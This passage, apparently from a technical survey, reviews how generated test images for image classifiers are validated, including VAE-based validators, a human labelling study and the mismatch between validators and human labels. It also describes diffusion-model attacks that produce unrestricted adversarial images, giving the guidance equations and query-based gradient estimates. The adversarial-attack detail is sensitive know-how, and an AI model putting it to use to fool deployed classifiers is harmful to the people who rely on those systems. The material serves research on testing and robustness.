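### A threshold from anomalous images

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced a validator that Riccio and Tonella call DAIV, short for distribution-aware input validation. Its VAE learns from the same images as the classifier under test. For each pixel $i$, the decoder returns a mean $\hat\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ instead of a single value. The validator calculates how probable the original image $x$ is under these distributions. If they are normal, the logarithm of this reconstruction probability is

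$$\log p(x) = -\sum_i \left[\frac{(x_i - \hat\mu_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2} + \log \hat\sigma_i\right] + \text{constant}$$

An image scores badly if its pixels are far from the predicted means, especially where the decoder expects little variation.

The tester also needs a threshold below which to reject images. Dola and colleagues chose it using a second dataset, whose images were the same size but showed different categories, and treated those images as invalid. They used Fashion-MNIST for the MNIST validator and CIFAR-10 for the SVHN validator. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which combines precision and recall and is high only if the validator rarely accepts invalid images or rejects valid ones.

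The best F-measures were 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN, where 1 is perfect. But digits are easy to distinguish from shirts, and a threshold that separates them well may still be wrong for a digit with a noisy background or an image halfway between a 5 and a 6.

Dola and colleagues applied the validator to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that combines running the network with symbolic analysis. Across eight classifiers, it classified an average of 42% of the tests as invalid. It rejected every DeepConcolic test. For DeepXplore on MNIST, it rejected over 90% of the images with a rectangle covering part of the digit but under 1% of those with several tiny rectangles.

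These percentages depend heavily on the model used to judge validity. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's MNIST tests for three classifiers and under 1% for the fourth. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, it rejected all of them. People later accepted nearly all the DLFuzz digits that Riccio and Tonella showed them, so many of the rejected tests were probably readable digits with faint noise.

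### Invalid tests and coverage scores

In an ordinary program, invalid inputs mostly exercise the code that checks inputs and reports errors. A neural network has no separate part for this, so a meaningless image activates many of the same neurons as a valid one. Dola and colleagues wanted to know whether invalid tests therefore raise neuron coverage and three related measures of how much of each neuron's output range the tests reach.

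Invalid tests can increase coverage. In one comparison, 100 valid DeepXplore tests activated 69% of the neurons in a small MNIST network, and adding 100 invalid tests raised this to 81%. In 72% of all comparisons between a tool's valid and invalid tests, the invalid tests had the same or higher coverage.

The 72% overstates the effect because it includes DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare. Without DeepConcolic, the published tables give 38 of 64 comparisons, or 59%, and five of those are ties at zero. Still, a tester who selects tests by coverage alone has no reason to prefer valid ones.

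Dola and colleagues then added the reconstruction probability to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search would favour images to which the VAE assigns a high probability. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. However, they used the same VAE to guide the search and to judge the results, and no person checked them.

### SelfOracle's threshold

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues developed SelfOracle to warn a self-driving car that it was entering conditions it had not trained for (*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019). SelfOracle needs no anomalous images. In a simulator, it predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead.

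SelfOracle uses the ordinary reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the $n$ pixel values of an image $x$ and those of its reconstruction $x'$:

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

If the error at each pixel is roughly normal, $e$ roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over the positive numbers with a shape parameter $\alpha$ and a rate parameter $\beta$. SelfOracle calculates $e$ for all the training images and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those errors most probable. The tester chooses an acceptable false alarm rate $\epsilon$, the share of ordinary images that the validator may reject, and the threshold is

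$$\theta = F^{-1}(1 - \epsilon)$$

where $F(e)$ is the fitted probability of an error no larger than $e$.

In one example from the driving data, $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$, so the mean error is $15/392 \approx 0.038$. A false alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065. Riccio and Tonella used a rate of 0.01%, which would raise the threshold here to about 0.086 and accept more images as valid.

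The false alarm rate determines how many ordinary images the validator rejects, but not how many invalid images pass. That depends on how badly the VAE reconstructs them.

### Five generators and 220 people

Riccio and Tonella tested DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and the feature perturbation method of Dunn and colleagues. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all meant to show a 5. For ImageNet, every tool except DeepJanus produced 20 images of pizza. They left DeepJanus out because they found no suitable hand-built model for photographs. They also gave SINVAD a BigGAN generator for ImageNet and changed DeepXplore to test one classifier instead of comparing several.

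Two Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image, and 220 workers took part in total. For digits, they could choose any digit or say that the image showed none. For ImageNet, they chose from pizza, the class the classifier had predicted, another real object and no real object. Each survey included an obvious image as an attention check. If the two workers disagreed about whether an image was valid, Riccio and Tonella discarded it.

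In the table, the percentages of valid images and true misclassifications are shares of the images on which the workers agreed. The last column is calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Dataset | Tool | Workers agreed | Valid | Valid images that kept their label | True misclassifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 74% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
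| MNIST | SINVAD | 96% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 60% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 74% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN | Feature perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
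| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 50% | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On MNIST, nearly all the images from the two tools with learned generators were valid, but only slightly more than half kept their label. DLFuzz did best because it hardly changes its seeds, which also means it finds little that is new. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the approaches by generating new images with a learned generator, validating them, and using them as seeds for small pixel changes.

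### House numbers that turned into other numbers

The workers agreed on 74 of SINVAD's house-number images and accepted 67 of them as house numbers, the second-highest rate for that dataset. But only about six of the 67 still looked like a 5, and one of the others had become a 1. About 8% of the 74 images were therefore true misclassifications. In most of the other cases, SINVAD had reported a failure although the digit had changed.

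A tester could easily miss this because the images look like real house numbers, the classifier's prediction differs from the expected label for every image, and both validators accepted all 100. If the tester then added them to the training data as 5s, most of the new labels would be wrong.

Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD does badly because, unlike the feature perturbation method, it doesn't keep the generator's activations within the range observed during training. That could explain unrecognisable images, but it explains a clear 1 less convincingly, since the generator can draw one with ordinary activations. SINVAD's fitness function is a more direct explanation, because it rejects every image whose prediction hasn't changed and never checks what the image shows. If the classifier is accurate, turning the image into a different digit may be the easiest way to change the prediction.

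The dataset may also be partly responsible. Only 50% of DLFuzz's valid house numbers kept their label, although its changes are supposed to be almost invisible. House numbers are small, and the crops often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may not always see the labelled digit even in the original photograph. DLFuzz's small changes can also add up. Human labels for the unaltered seeds would have helped to separate these explanations, but Riccio and Tonella report none. Still, SINVAD's 9% is far below the rates for DLFuzz and DeepXplore, so poor photographs can't explain most of the difference.

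### When the validators disagreed with people

DeepJanus also kept only 9% of its labels on SVHN, but its validator results were very different from SINVAD's. DAIV accepted none of its images and SelfOracle accepted 1%, while people saw a house number in 61%.

DeepJanus used the same curve model as for MNIST, so it turned coloured photographs into black-and-white pictures that kept the digits' contours. A person can read a digit in any colours, but a VAE trained to rebuild coloured photographs can't accurately rebuild the black-and-white versions, so the validators flagged them as unfamiliar. The pictures were unlike the training data, but that doesn't mean people couldn't read them.

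The same difference affected results on MNIST, where the background is always black. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people accepted, because of faint noise that did not bother people. SelfOracle accepted all 99.

On ImageNet, the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted every image. People rejected two of DeepXplore's 20 images and four of the ten SINVAD images on which they agreed. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet contains such varied textures, edges and colours that a VAE trained on it can rebuild almost anything made from them. Some of SINVAD's images were incoherent patchworks of these details, so the VAE rebuilt them well even though they showed no real object. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) had already found that generative models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than the meaning of images.

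DAIV had a further problem on ImageNet, where Riccio and Tonella used celebrity faces as the anomalous images. The VAE also reconstructed many of the faces well, so the scores for the two datasets overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. Anomalous images therefore need to differ from the training data in visual detail as well as category, and such images are hard to find when the training data are as varied as ImageNet.

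### What 78% accuracy hides

Averaged over tools and datasets, the validators agreed with people about 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. However, most of the images were valid, so a program that accepted every image would also have scored well. The table compares the validators with such a program, averaged over the tools.

| Dataset | DAIV | SelfOracle | Accepting every image |
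|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| SVHN | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The published counts are even less favourable. Across the study, people agreed that 95 images were invalid. SelfOracle rejected 29 of them, all house numbers generated by DeepJanus, but it rejected nearly every image in that set. DAIV rejected 40, of which 30 were house numbers from DeepJanus and ten were house numbers from DeepXplore. In the DeepXplore set, 24% of the images DAIV rejected were invalid, almost the same as the 22% among those it accepted.

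The validators seemed to respond to the style of a tool's images and showed no sign of separating valid from invalid images made by the same tool. A stricter threshold would not necessarily help. Among DeepXplore's MNIST images, SelfOracle accepted all 18 that people found invalid and rejected 60 that people could read, so the invalid images had lower reconstruction errors than most of the valid ones. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some digits almost entirely white or black, and nearly uniform images are probably easy to reconstruct.

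The 78% figure has nevertheless led to further use of automated validators. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) validates its test images with SelfOracle and cites the high agreement with people. Maryam and colleagues, however, left automated validators out of their 2024 study because such programs overlook changed labels.

Neither DAIV nor SelfOracle receives the expected label, so a clear 1 made from a 5 should pass. Giving a generative model the label might not help much. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) examines models that estimate how likely an image is for a given class. To be certain of the correct class among $C$ classes with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough for the log-likelihood under that class to exceed the others by

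$$\log C + \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

For ten classes and $\delta = 0.00001$, this is less than 14. The log-likelihood of a whole image is in the thousands and varies by much more than 14 between images. A wrong label therefore barely changes the total, even if the model assigns a much higher likelihood to the right one. Comparing the image's likelihood under each class would reveal the difference, but this uses the model as another classifier, which makes its own mistakes.

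### Limits of the human study

In Riccio and Tonella's study, every digit was meant to be a 5 and every photograph was meant to show a pizza. Small changes to its strokes can turn a 5 into a 3 or a 6, so other digits might have kept their labels at a different rate. Acceptance rates for Song and colleagues' adversarial digits had also varied widely by digit.

The ImageNet results are based on very few images. All 20 feature perturbation images were true misclassifications, but the 95% confidence interval for this rate extends down to about 83%. SINVAD's 60% validity rate comes from the ten images on which the workers agreed. The list of answers also offered "pizza" for every photograph, which may have helped people see a pizza.

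Discarding the images that workers disagreed about removes the most doubtful ones, since people can hardly label an image confidently if one sees a digit and another doesn't. This matters most on SVHN, where the workers disagreed about 24% to 32% of each tool's images. Counting SINVAD's 26 disputed SVHN images as failures would lower its rate of true misclassifications from 8% to about 6%. A later benchmark, *CNS-Bench* (2025), recorded this kind of doubt by giving its labellers a middle answer for images that only partly resemble the named class.

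Tonella had also helped develop SelfOracle and DeepJanus. The results don't look especially favourable to either, since DeepJanus had the fewest true misclassifications on SVHN, but replication by another group would be useful.

### Why a better classifier makes the labels worse

Even a generator that is nearly always right can cause most of the reported failures. Suppose a tester asks a generator for 10,000 images of a 5 (all the rates here are invented). The generator draws something else in 2% of cases, and the classifier mislabels 1% of the images that do show a 5. The outcome is:

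1. The generator draws 9,800 proper 5s and 200 other digits.
2. The classifier mislabels 1% of the proper 5s, which makes 98 true misclassifications.
3. It returns something other than 5 for the 200 other digits, nearly always correctly.
4. The tester sees 298 disagreements, and 200 of them, or 67%, are the generator's fault.

If the generator's error rate is $g$ and the classifier's is $c$, and the classifier never happens to call a wrongly drawn digit a 5, the generator's share of the disagreements is

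$$\frac{g}{g + (1-g)\,c}$$

With $g$ fixed at 2%, the share depends on the quality of the classifier:

| Classifier's error rate | True misclassifications | Generator's mistakes | Generator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 200 | 17% |
| 1% | 98 | 200 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

The generator is equally good in all three cases, so as the classifier improves, a larger share of the disagreements come from the generator's mistakes. For at least half of the disagreements to be real classifier mistakes, the generator must make roughly no more mistakes than the classifier. This is hard to achieve when the classifier is 99% accurate, and testers of good classifiers need new test images the most.

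Correct predictions can also be counted as mistakes on real photographs if the labels are imperfect. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake a few top ImageNet models made on a set of test images where the best models had reached about 97% accuracy. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, while another 40% or so were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

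Riccio and Tonella's earlier DeepJanus experiment also fits the pattern, since people misread more of the digits that had fooled the better classifier. But a search produced those digits, so the simple formula doesn't predict the exact proportions.

### What a search does to the proportions

The formula assumes that the tester draws images at random. A search targets disagreements, whether the classifier or the generator causes them, so it can raise or lower the proportion caused by the classifier.

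A search that moves outwards from a seed, like Zhao and colleagues', has to go further before a better classifier makes a mistake, so more of the images it reports have changed class. Optimisation can also find generator failures that random sampling would seldom reach. In Byun and colleagues' MNIST experiment, a person rejected about twice as many of the classifier failures found by search as of those found by random sampling.

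When Dunn and colleagues retrained a GAN to fool a classifier, people saw the requested digit in a larger share of the misclassified images than before. The retraining apparently increased the classifier's mistakes faster than the generator's. Search therefore doesn't always lower the share of misclassified images that are valid, and its effect has to be measured for each combination of search, generator and classifier.

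### When one VAE checks another

DAIV accepted 97% of SINVAD's images on MNIST and all of them on SVHN, while SelfOracle accepted all of them on both datasets. A VAE generated these images, and the validator was another VAE trained on the same data, so the two could easily share weaknesses. If the generator's VAE treats a blend of a 3 and a 5 as a natural image, the validator's VAE may do the same and reconstruct it almost perfectly.

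The clearest evidence that such blind spots exist comes from Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. They begin with a linear autoencoder, which compresses an image by projecting it onto a flat subspace. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span this subspace. Encoding and decoding an image $a$, written as a row of numbers, gives $aVV^T$. Now take any image of the form $a = cV^T$, where $c$ is a latent vector:

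$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

The middle step works because $V^TV$ is the identity matrix. The reconstruction is perfect for every $c$, however large, so an image can be arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have zero error. Every image the decoder can produce has this form.

Real autoencoders aren't linear, so Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional one, with a two-dimensional latent space, on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a point outside the region where the training digits lay and got an image that shared some features with those digits but didn't resemble any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, whereas the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. A validator based on this autoencoder would have rated the image as more normal than every training digit.

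They found a similar image between the classes of an autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s. It mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits. This is especially relevant to testing because a search for changed predictions often ends between classes.

These numbers may not apply directly to SINVAD, because Bouman and Heskes used plain autoencoders and the same network generated and checked each image, whereas Riccio and Tonella used separately trained VAEs. The blind spots also appeared only for some combinations of digits and random starting weights, but a tester can't tell in advance whether a particular validator has them. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the link between unfamiliar images and high reconstruction error as generally unreliable.

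Bouman and Heskes recommend testing the validator by searching its latent space for strange images that it rebuilds well. A tester could also use a validator that works differently from the generator. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), Ghobari, Amini and colleagues combine 13 measures of how an altered image differs from its original, including the VAE's error. A small classifier uses these measures to judge whether the image is valid, and refers it to a person when its confidence is too low. On photographs with simulated weather and other alterations, this method had an average accuracy of 97%, considerably higher than using the VAE's error alone. However, it needs an original image for comparison, so it can't check an image generated from a random latent vector.

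## Diffusion models as a source of unrestricted adversarial examples, 2023–2026

In 2023, attackers began to replace VAEs and GANs with diffusion models, which generate more realistic images and build each one over many small steps. An attack can intervene at any of these steps, so it no longer depends on one large change to a latent vector. The image's true class can still change during the attack, and most attack papers check for this with automatic scores rather than human raters.

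### Many small pushes

Song and colleagues' attack moves one latent vector, and the GAN turns the result into an image in a single pass. In a diffusion model, each denoising step, starting from pure noise $x_T$, has the form

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t, y) + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu(x_t, y)$ is the model's best guess at the next version for class $y$, $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise. The model finds $\mu$ by predicting the noise in $x_t$ twice, once with the class label and once without. It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

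$$\tilde\epsilon_t = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

A larger weight $w$ pulls the image more strongly towards class $y$. This technique is called classifier-free guidance.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, add a second pull, towards a wrong class $y_a$ that the attacker wants the classifier under test to return. After each ordinary step, they compute

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, g$$

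where $p_f(y_a \mid x)$ is the classifier's score for $y_a$, $g$ is the gradient of the logarithm of that score at $x = x_{t-1}$, and $s$ sets the strength of the push. The diffusion model keeps drawing class $y$, while the classifier's gradient moves the drawing towards whatever the classifier takes for $y_a$.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. The attacker wants to sample from

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y_a) \;\propto\; p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

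The first factor is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the logarithm of the second factor is roughly linear near $\mu$, with gradient $g$, the product is also a normal distribution, with mean $\mu + \sigma_t^2 g$ and the same variance. The scale $s$ is an extra setting that the attacker tunes.

A second kind of guidance changes the starting noise. When an image is finished, the attack computes the classifier's gradient for it, adds this to the noise, and generates the image again:

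$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + \bar\sigma_T^2\, a\, \nabla_{x_0} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_0)$$

Here $a$ is the strength, $\bar\sigma_T$ is the noise level at the start, and $x_0$ is the finished image. The attack repeats this up to ten times on MNIST and five times on ImageNet. The justification is weaker here, because the derivation uses a linear approximation that holds only when $x_T$, which is noise, is close to $x_0$. The classifier was also not trained on noisy images, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance has little effect in the early denoising steps.

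### Why GAN latents seemed too sensitive

Dai and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning GANs. First, a GAN's generator learns to generate images from vectors that follow a normal distribution, and a vector pushed along a classifier's gradient no longer follows that distribution. Second, the latent vector is short, so a small change to it can alter the whole content of the image. They expect GAN-based attacks to produce distorted images and "flipped-label" images, which actually show the target class. In a diffusion model, each push is tiny and acts on a much larger array of numbers, and later steps clean the image.

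Small pushes can add up over many steps. As an invented example, suppose $\sigma_t = 0.1$, $s = 0.7$ and one component of the gradient is 5. The push is then $0.01 \times 0.7 \times 5 = 0.035$, about a third of the typical random noise at that step. Over 50 such steps in the same direction, the pushes total 1.75, while the random noise partly cancels and typically reaches about 0.7. The diffusion model's own corrections may undo some of this, but the equations don't limit the total change or ensure that the class stays the same.

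A small human study supports the comparison with GANs. Twenty people looked for flipped labels among 50 MNIST digits from each method. They judged the label to be flipped in 425 of 1,000 cases for Song and colleagues' attack and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. The difference is large, but 50 digits is a small sample, and the researchers were comparing their own method, AdvDiff, with a rival's. In Song and colleagues' own evaluation, workers had accepted 85% to 89% of the attack's digits. Even AdvDiff's rate of about 10% is high for testing, because about one in ten reported failures would be a false alarm for this reason alone.

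### Success rates and image quality

On MNIST, AdvDiff fooled an adversarially trained LeNet with 88.6% of its images, compared with 79.4% for the GAN attack. On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues used BigGAN for the GAN attack and a latent diffusion model for AdvDiff. The table shows their results for ResNet50 classifiers. FID compares the features of a set of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that lie close to real ones.

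| Attack | Fooled ordinary network | Fooled adversarially trained network | FID, without and with attack | Precision, without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN attack with BigGAN | 96.8% | 81.5% | 19.3, 25.4 | 0.95, 0.81 |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 92.4% | 12.3, 16.2 | 0.94, 0.90 |
| AdvDiff, any wrong class | 99.5% | 94.5% | 12.3, 22.8 | 0.94, 0.85 |

AdvDiff's images have a better FID than the BigGAN attack's because its generator was better to begin with. The attack raised FID by just under a third for both generators. Precision does favour AdvDiff, because it fell much less than for BigGAN. The Inception score fell by 48% for BigGAN and only 10% for AdvDiff, but as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, that score also drops when images fool the classifier used to compute it.

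Other classifiers' labels for the same images give some indirect evidence of whether the images still show the requested class. If an image had become the target class, other good classifiers should also reject the requested one. ResNet-152, Inception v3 and ViT-B rejected the requested class for 15% to 21% of AdvDiff's images, compared with 30% to 35% of BigGAN's. The rates were 36% to 52% for the version that accepts any wrong class. A fourth classifier, BEiT, rejected most images from every generator-based attack, so its results are little help here. The pattern fits the human study, but it can't show whether an image's true class changed or several classifiers made the same mistake.

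Dai and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on AdvDiff's images, using 1,000 per class. Its accuracy rose from 7.9% to 32.0% under the same attack and from 99.0% to 99.2% on ordinary digits. Training on pixel perturbations instead reduced accuracy on ordinary digits to 95.2%. The gain under attack is modest because, as they point out, the attack can start from unlimited new noise.

### Editing a photograph through its noise

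AdvDiff generates a new image and uses the requested class as its label. Other diffusion attacks start from a labelled photograph. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the attack inverts the photograph into the diffusion model's latent space, alters it either before inversion or in the latent space, and generates an image that the classifier gets wrong.

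Inversion relies on DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model without fresh noise at each step. The same starting noise then always gives the same image, and the steps can also run approximately backwards, from image to noise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, build their attack on this, using Stable Diffusion:

1. Write a caption for the photograph with an image-captioning model, and run DDIM backwards to get the noise $z_T$.
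2. Correct the errors that build up during inversion by adjusting the model's representation of an empty prompt at each step, until $z_T$ regenerates the photograph accurately.
3. Search for a change $\delta$ to the noise, with no value above $\kappa$, that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(f(\bar z_0), y\big) - \beta\,\text{MSE}(\bar z_0, z_0), \qquad \bar z_0 = \Omega(z_T + \delta)$$

$\Omega$ stands for the whole denoising process. $z_0$ is the original image and $\bar z_0$ is the new one. The first term is the classifier's error for the correct label $y$. The second penalises the mean squared difference from the original, with $\beta = 0.1$.

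Computing the gradient through all the denoising steps takes too much memory, so the attack replaces it with the gradient at the finished image, multiplied by a constant of about 14.58. The constant has no effect, because the attack rescales the gradient and then uses only its sign. In effect, the attack assumes that changing one number in the noise changes the corresponding number in the finished latent image in the same direction. This approximation works well enough to fool other classifiers, and Chen, Li and colleagues report that the attack beats earlier ones by 13.3 to 50.4 percentage points on ordinary networks.

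The label comes from the photograph, as in Zhao and colleagues' GAN search, and a limit on $\delta$ restricts how much the noise can change. This limit does little to restrict changes to the picture. In a later comparison, the attack added an extra aircraft to one photograph and redrew the surroundings in others.

Inverting an image only partly is one way to keep more of the original. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents DiffAttack, which is unrelated to the attack of the same name on diffusion purifiers. It uses the last five of 20 denoising steps, when much of the layout is already fixed. It also adds structures that preserve the content, and tries to draw the diffusion model's attention away from the object. *SCA* (2024) adds guidance about the image's meaning. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial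 Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) presents APA, which treats visual consistency and attack strength as conflicting goals and optimises them in two stages.

AdvDiffuser (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is harder to classify as a method that generates new images or one that alters existing ones. According to *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024), it generates new images and perturbs every denoising step, as AdvDiff does. But Chen, Gao and colleagues also compare its results with original images, and report changes six times smaller than those of an earlier attack, as measured by LPIPS. AdvDiffuser uses the standard gradient steps of a pixel attack, without AdvDiff's scaling by the noise level. When Dai and colleagues reimplemented it on their own diffusion model, precision fell from 0.94 to 0.70.

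### IDATA: longer edits with less memory

Pan, Chen and colleagues designed *IDATA* (August 2026) to change the image earlier in the denoising process without approximating the gradient. Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. IDATA avoids this by making each step exactly reversible and recomputing earlier results as needed.

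It does this with two copies of the latent image, $z^x$ and $z^y$. A denoising step updates each copy using noise predicted from the other:

$$u^x = a_t z^x + b_t\,\epsilon(z^y), \qquad u^y = a_t z^y + b_t\,\epsilon(u^x)$$

The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ come from the noise schedule. To undo the step, the program recomputes $\epsilon(u^x)$, subtracts it from $u^y$ to recover $z^y$, and then recovers $z^x$ the same way. Another reversible step mixes the two copies to keep them close together.

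The second change restricts the perturbation to the latent image's local averages, which carry the broad shapes. A wavelet transform separates these from the local differences, which carry fine detail. IDATA uses 50 denoising steps, adds the perturbation 20 steps before the end, and improves it over 20 rounds while penalising LPIPS distance from the original.

The test of IDATA is a transfer attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacker alters the photographs using full access to one classifier, the surrogate, then tries them on ten others. Depending on which of four surrogates was used, an average of 43.0% to 65.0% of the altered images fooled the other classifiers. IDATA beat the best rival by only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, though its images stayed closer to the originals. The success rates include ordinary mistakes, since the classifiers already misclassified about 11% of the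 unaltered photographs.

In tests of the separate parts, the reversible steps reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 GB and left the success rate almost unchanged. The restriction to local averages made the changes less visible, reducing LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, but it also lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%. The paper says that this restriction improves transfer, which these figures contradict.

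IDATA's images also lost less of their effect after purification. With Mixer-B as both surrogate and target, DiffPure reduced the attack success rate by 6.8 points, compared with at least 12.4 for the rival methods. This helps an attacker, but it also gives a tester reason to inspect the images closely, since a change that survives purification is more likely to be part of the picture's content.

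### Asking the classifier at every step

Transfer attacks depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) instead presents an attack that queries the target itself, with access to its output scores but not its gradients.

The attack inverts a photograph over the last five of 20 denoising steps. At the starting noise and after each step, it estimates which change would raise the score of the wrong class that currently ranks highest. The strongest of the six estimators they tried adds random noise $u_k$ to the latent image $x$ and measures how the log score $S$ responds:

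$$\hat g = \sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x)}{q\,\eta}\,u_k$$

Directions that raise the score count positively, and those that lower it negatively. The attack moves each latent number by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of $\hat g$, keeping it within 0.1 of its value before that step's attack. With 60 or 120 queries at each of six points, one image takes at most 360 or 720 queries.

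Two optional forms of guidance also change what the diffusion model draws. The first adds a pull towards the runner-up class:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(c_{\text{ori}}) - \epsilon(\varnothing)] + s\,[\epsilon(c_{\text{tar}}) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

Here $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ is the noise prediction without a class, $c_{\text{ori}}$ is the prompt for the correct class, and $c_{\text{tar}}$ is the prompt for the runner-up. The second form searches for a small change to the embedding of the original prompt. *SD-NAE* had already used a similar idea in 2023, changing the embedding of the class word in the prompt while keeping the image's latent vector fixed.

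The researchers attacked eleven classifiers with 1,000 photographs. The table gives average accuracy after the attack for the strongest estimator, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| APA, strongest transfer attack | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Queries only | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Queries only | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
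| Queries and strong runner-up guidance | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |
| Queries and prompt search | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |

APA never queries the target, so the comparison with it is between attackers with different access. Among the query attacks, adding the prompt search to 360 queries improves on those queries alone, but spending a similar number of extra queries on the image works better. The guidance is also weak by itself, as two of the classifiers still had between 68% and 89% accuracy without the changes to the latent image.

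Runner-up guidance makes the label more doubtful. At its strong setting, $s$ and $w$ are both 2.5, so the wrong class gets the same weight as the right one. The photograph's layout is mostly fixed by then, which limits the effect, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance can introduce features of the competing class.

To illustrate the method, they attacked points drawn from three overlapping normal distributions, one for each class. Runner-up guidance fooled the classifier in all 100 runs, while the query attack alone succeeded in 10%. Because the most probable class of any point was known, they could have checked exactly how many of the final points were still most probable under their original class, but they don't report this number.

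### What the checks measure

The attack papers give several kinds of evidence that a successful image is a fair test, mostly about how realistic the image is or how close it is to the original.

| Evidence | Used for | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| People say whether the label has flipped | AdvDiff, on MNIST only | Whether the label survives |
| LPIPS, SSIM and similar scores | AdvDiff, AdvDiffuser, IDATA, score-based attack | Likeness to a reference image |
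| FID | The same four attacks | Realism of a whole set of images |
| BRISQUE, NIQE | AdvDiff, score-based attack | How natural one image's statistics are |
| Requested class or prompt | AdvDiff, and as support for attacks on photographs | What the generator was supposed to draw |

FID cannot detect a changed label because it compares two sets of images without using the class each image was meant to show. If an attack turned every requested mushroom into a perfect teapot and every teapot into a perfect mushroom, FID would stay the same, although every label would be wrong. FID can detect widespread distortion, which is relevant to validity, but a set with a good score may still contain some meaningless images.

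BRISQUE and NIQE score each image separately, but they don't account for its class either. They also don't reliably give altered images worse scores than real ones. In the November experiments, the original photographs had a BRISQUE score of 17.58, while images from one version of the attack scored 14.90, and lower scores count as more natural.

When the original image has a label, a similarity score can be evidence of whether the edited image keeps it. This is the old distance argument with a better measure of distance, so it becomes less convincing as larger changes are permitted. The change needed to alter the label also depends on the task. Pan, Chen and colleagues tested IDATA on datasets of 200 bird species and of different car models as well. An edit that leaves a bird looking almost the same might alter the marking that separates two species, and LPIPS doesn't show whether it did.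 An ordinary survey might not either, since the labellers would need to know birds.

The requested class is the weakest evidence, since people had rejected many of even the unaltered BigGAN images in Dunn and colleagues' study.

### Looking unmodified and keeping a label

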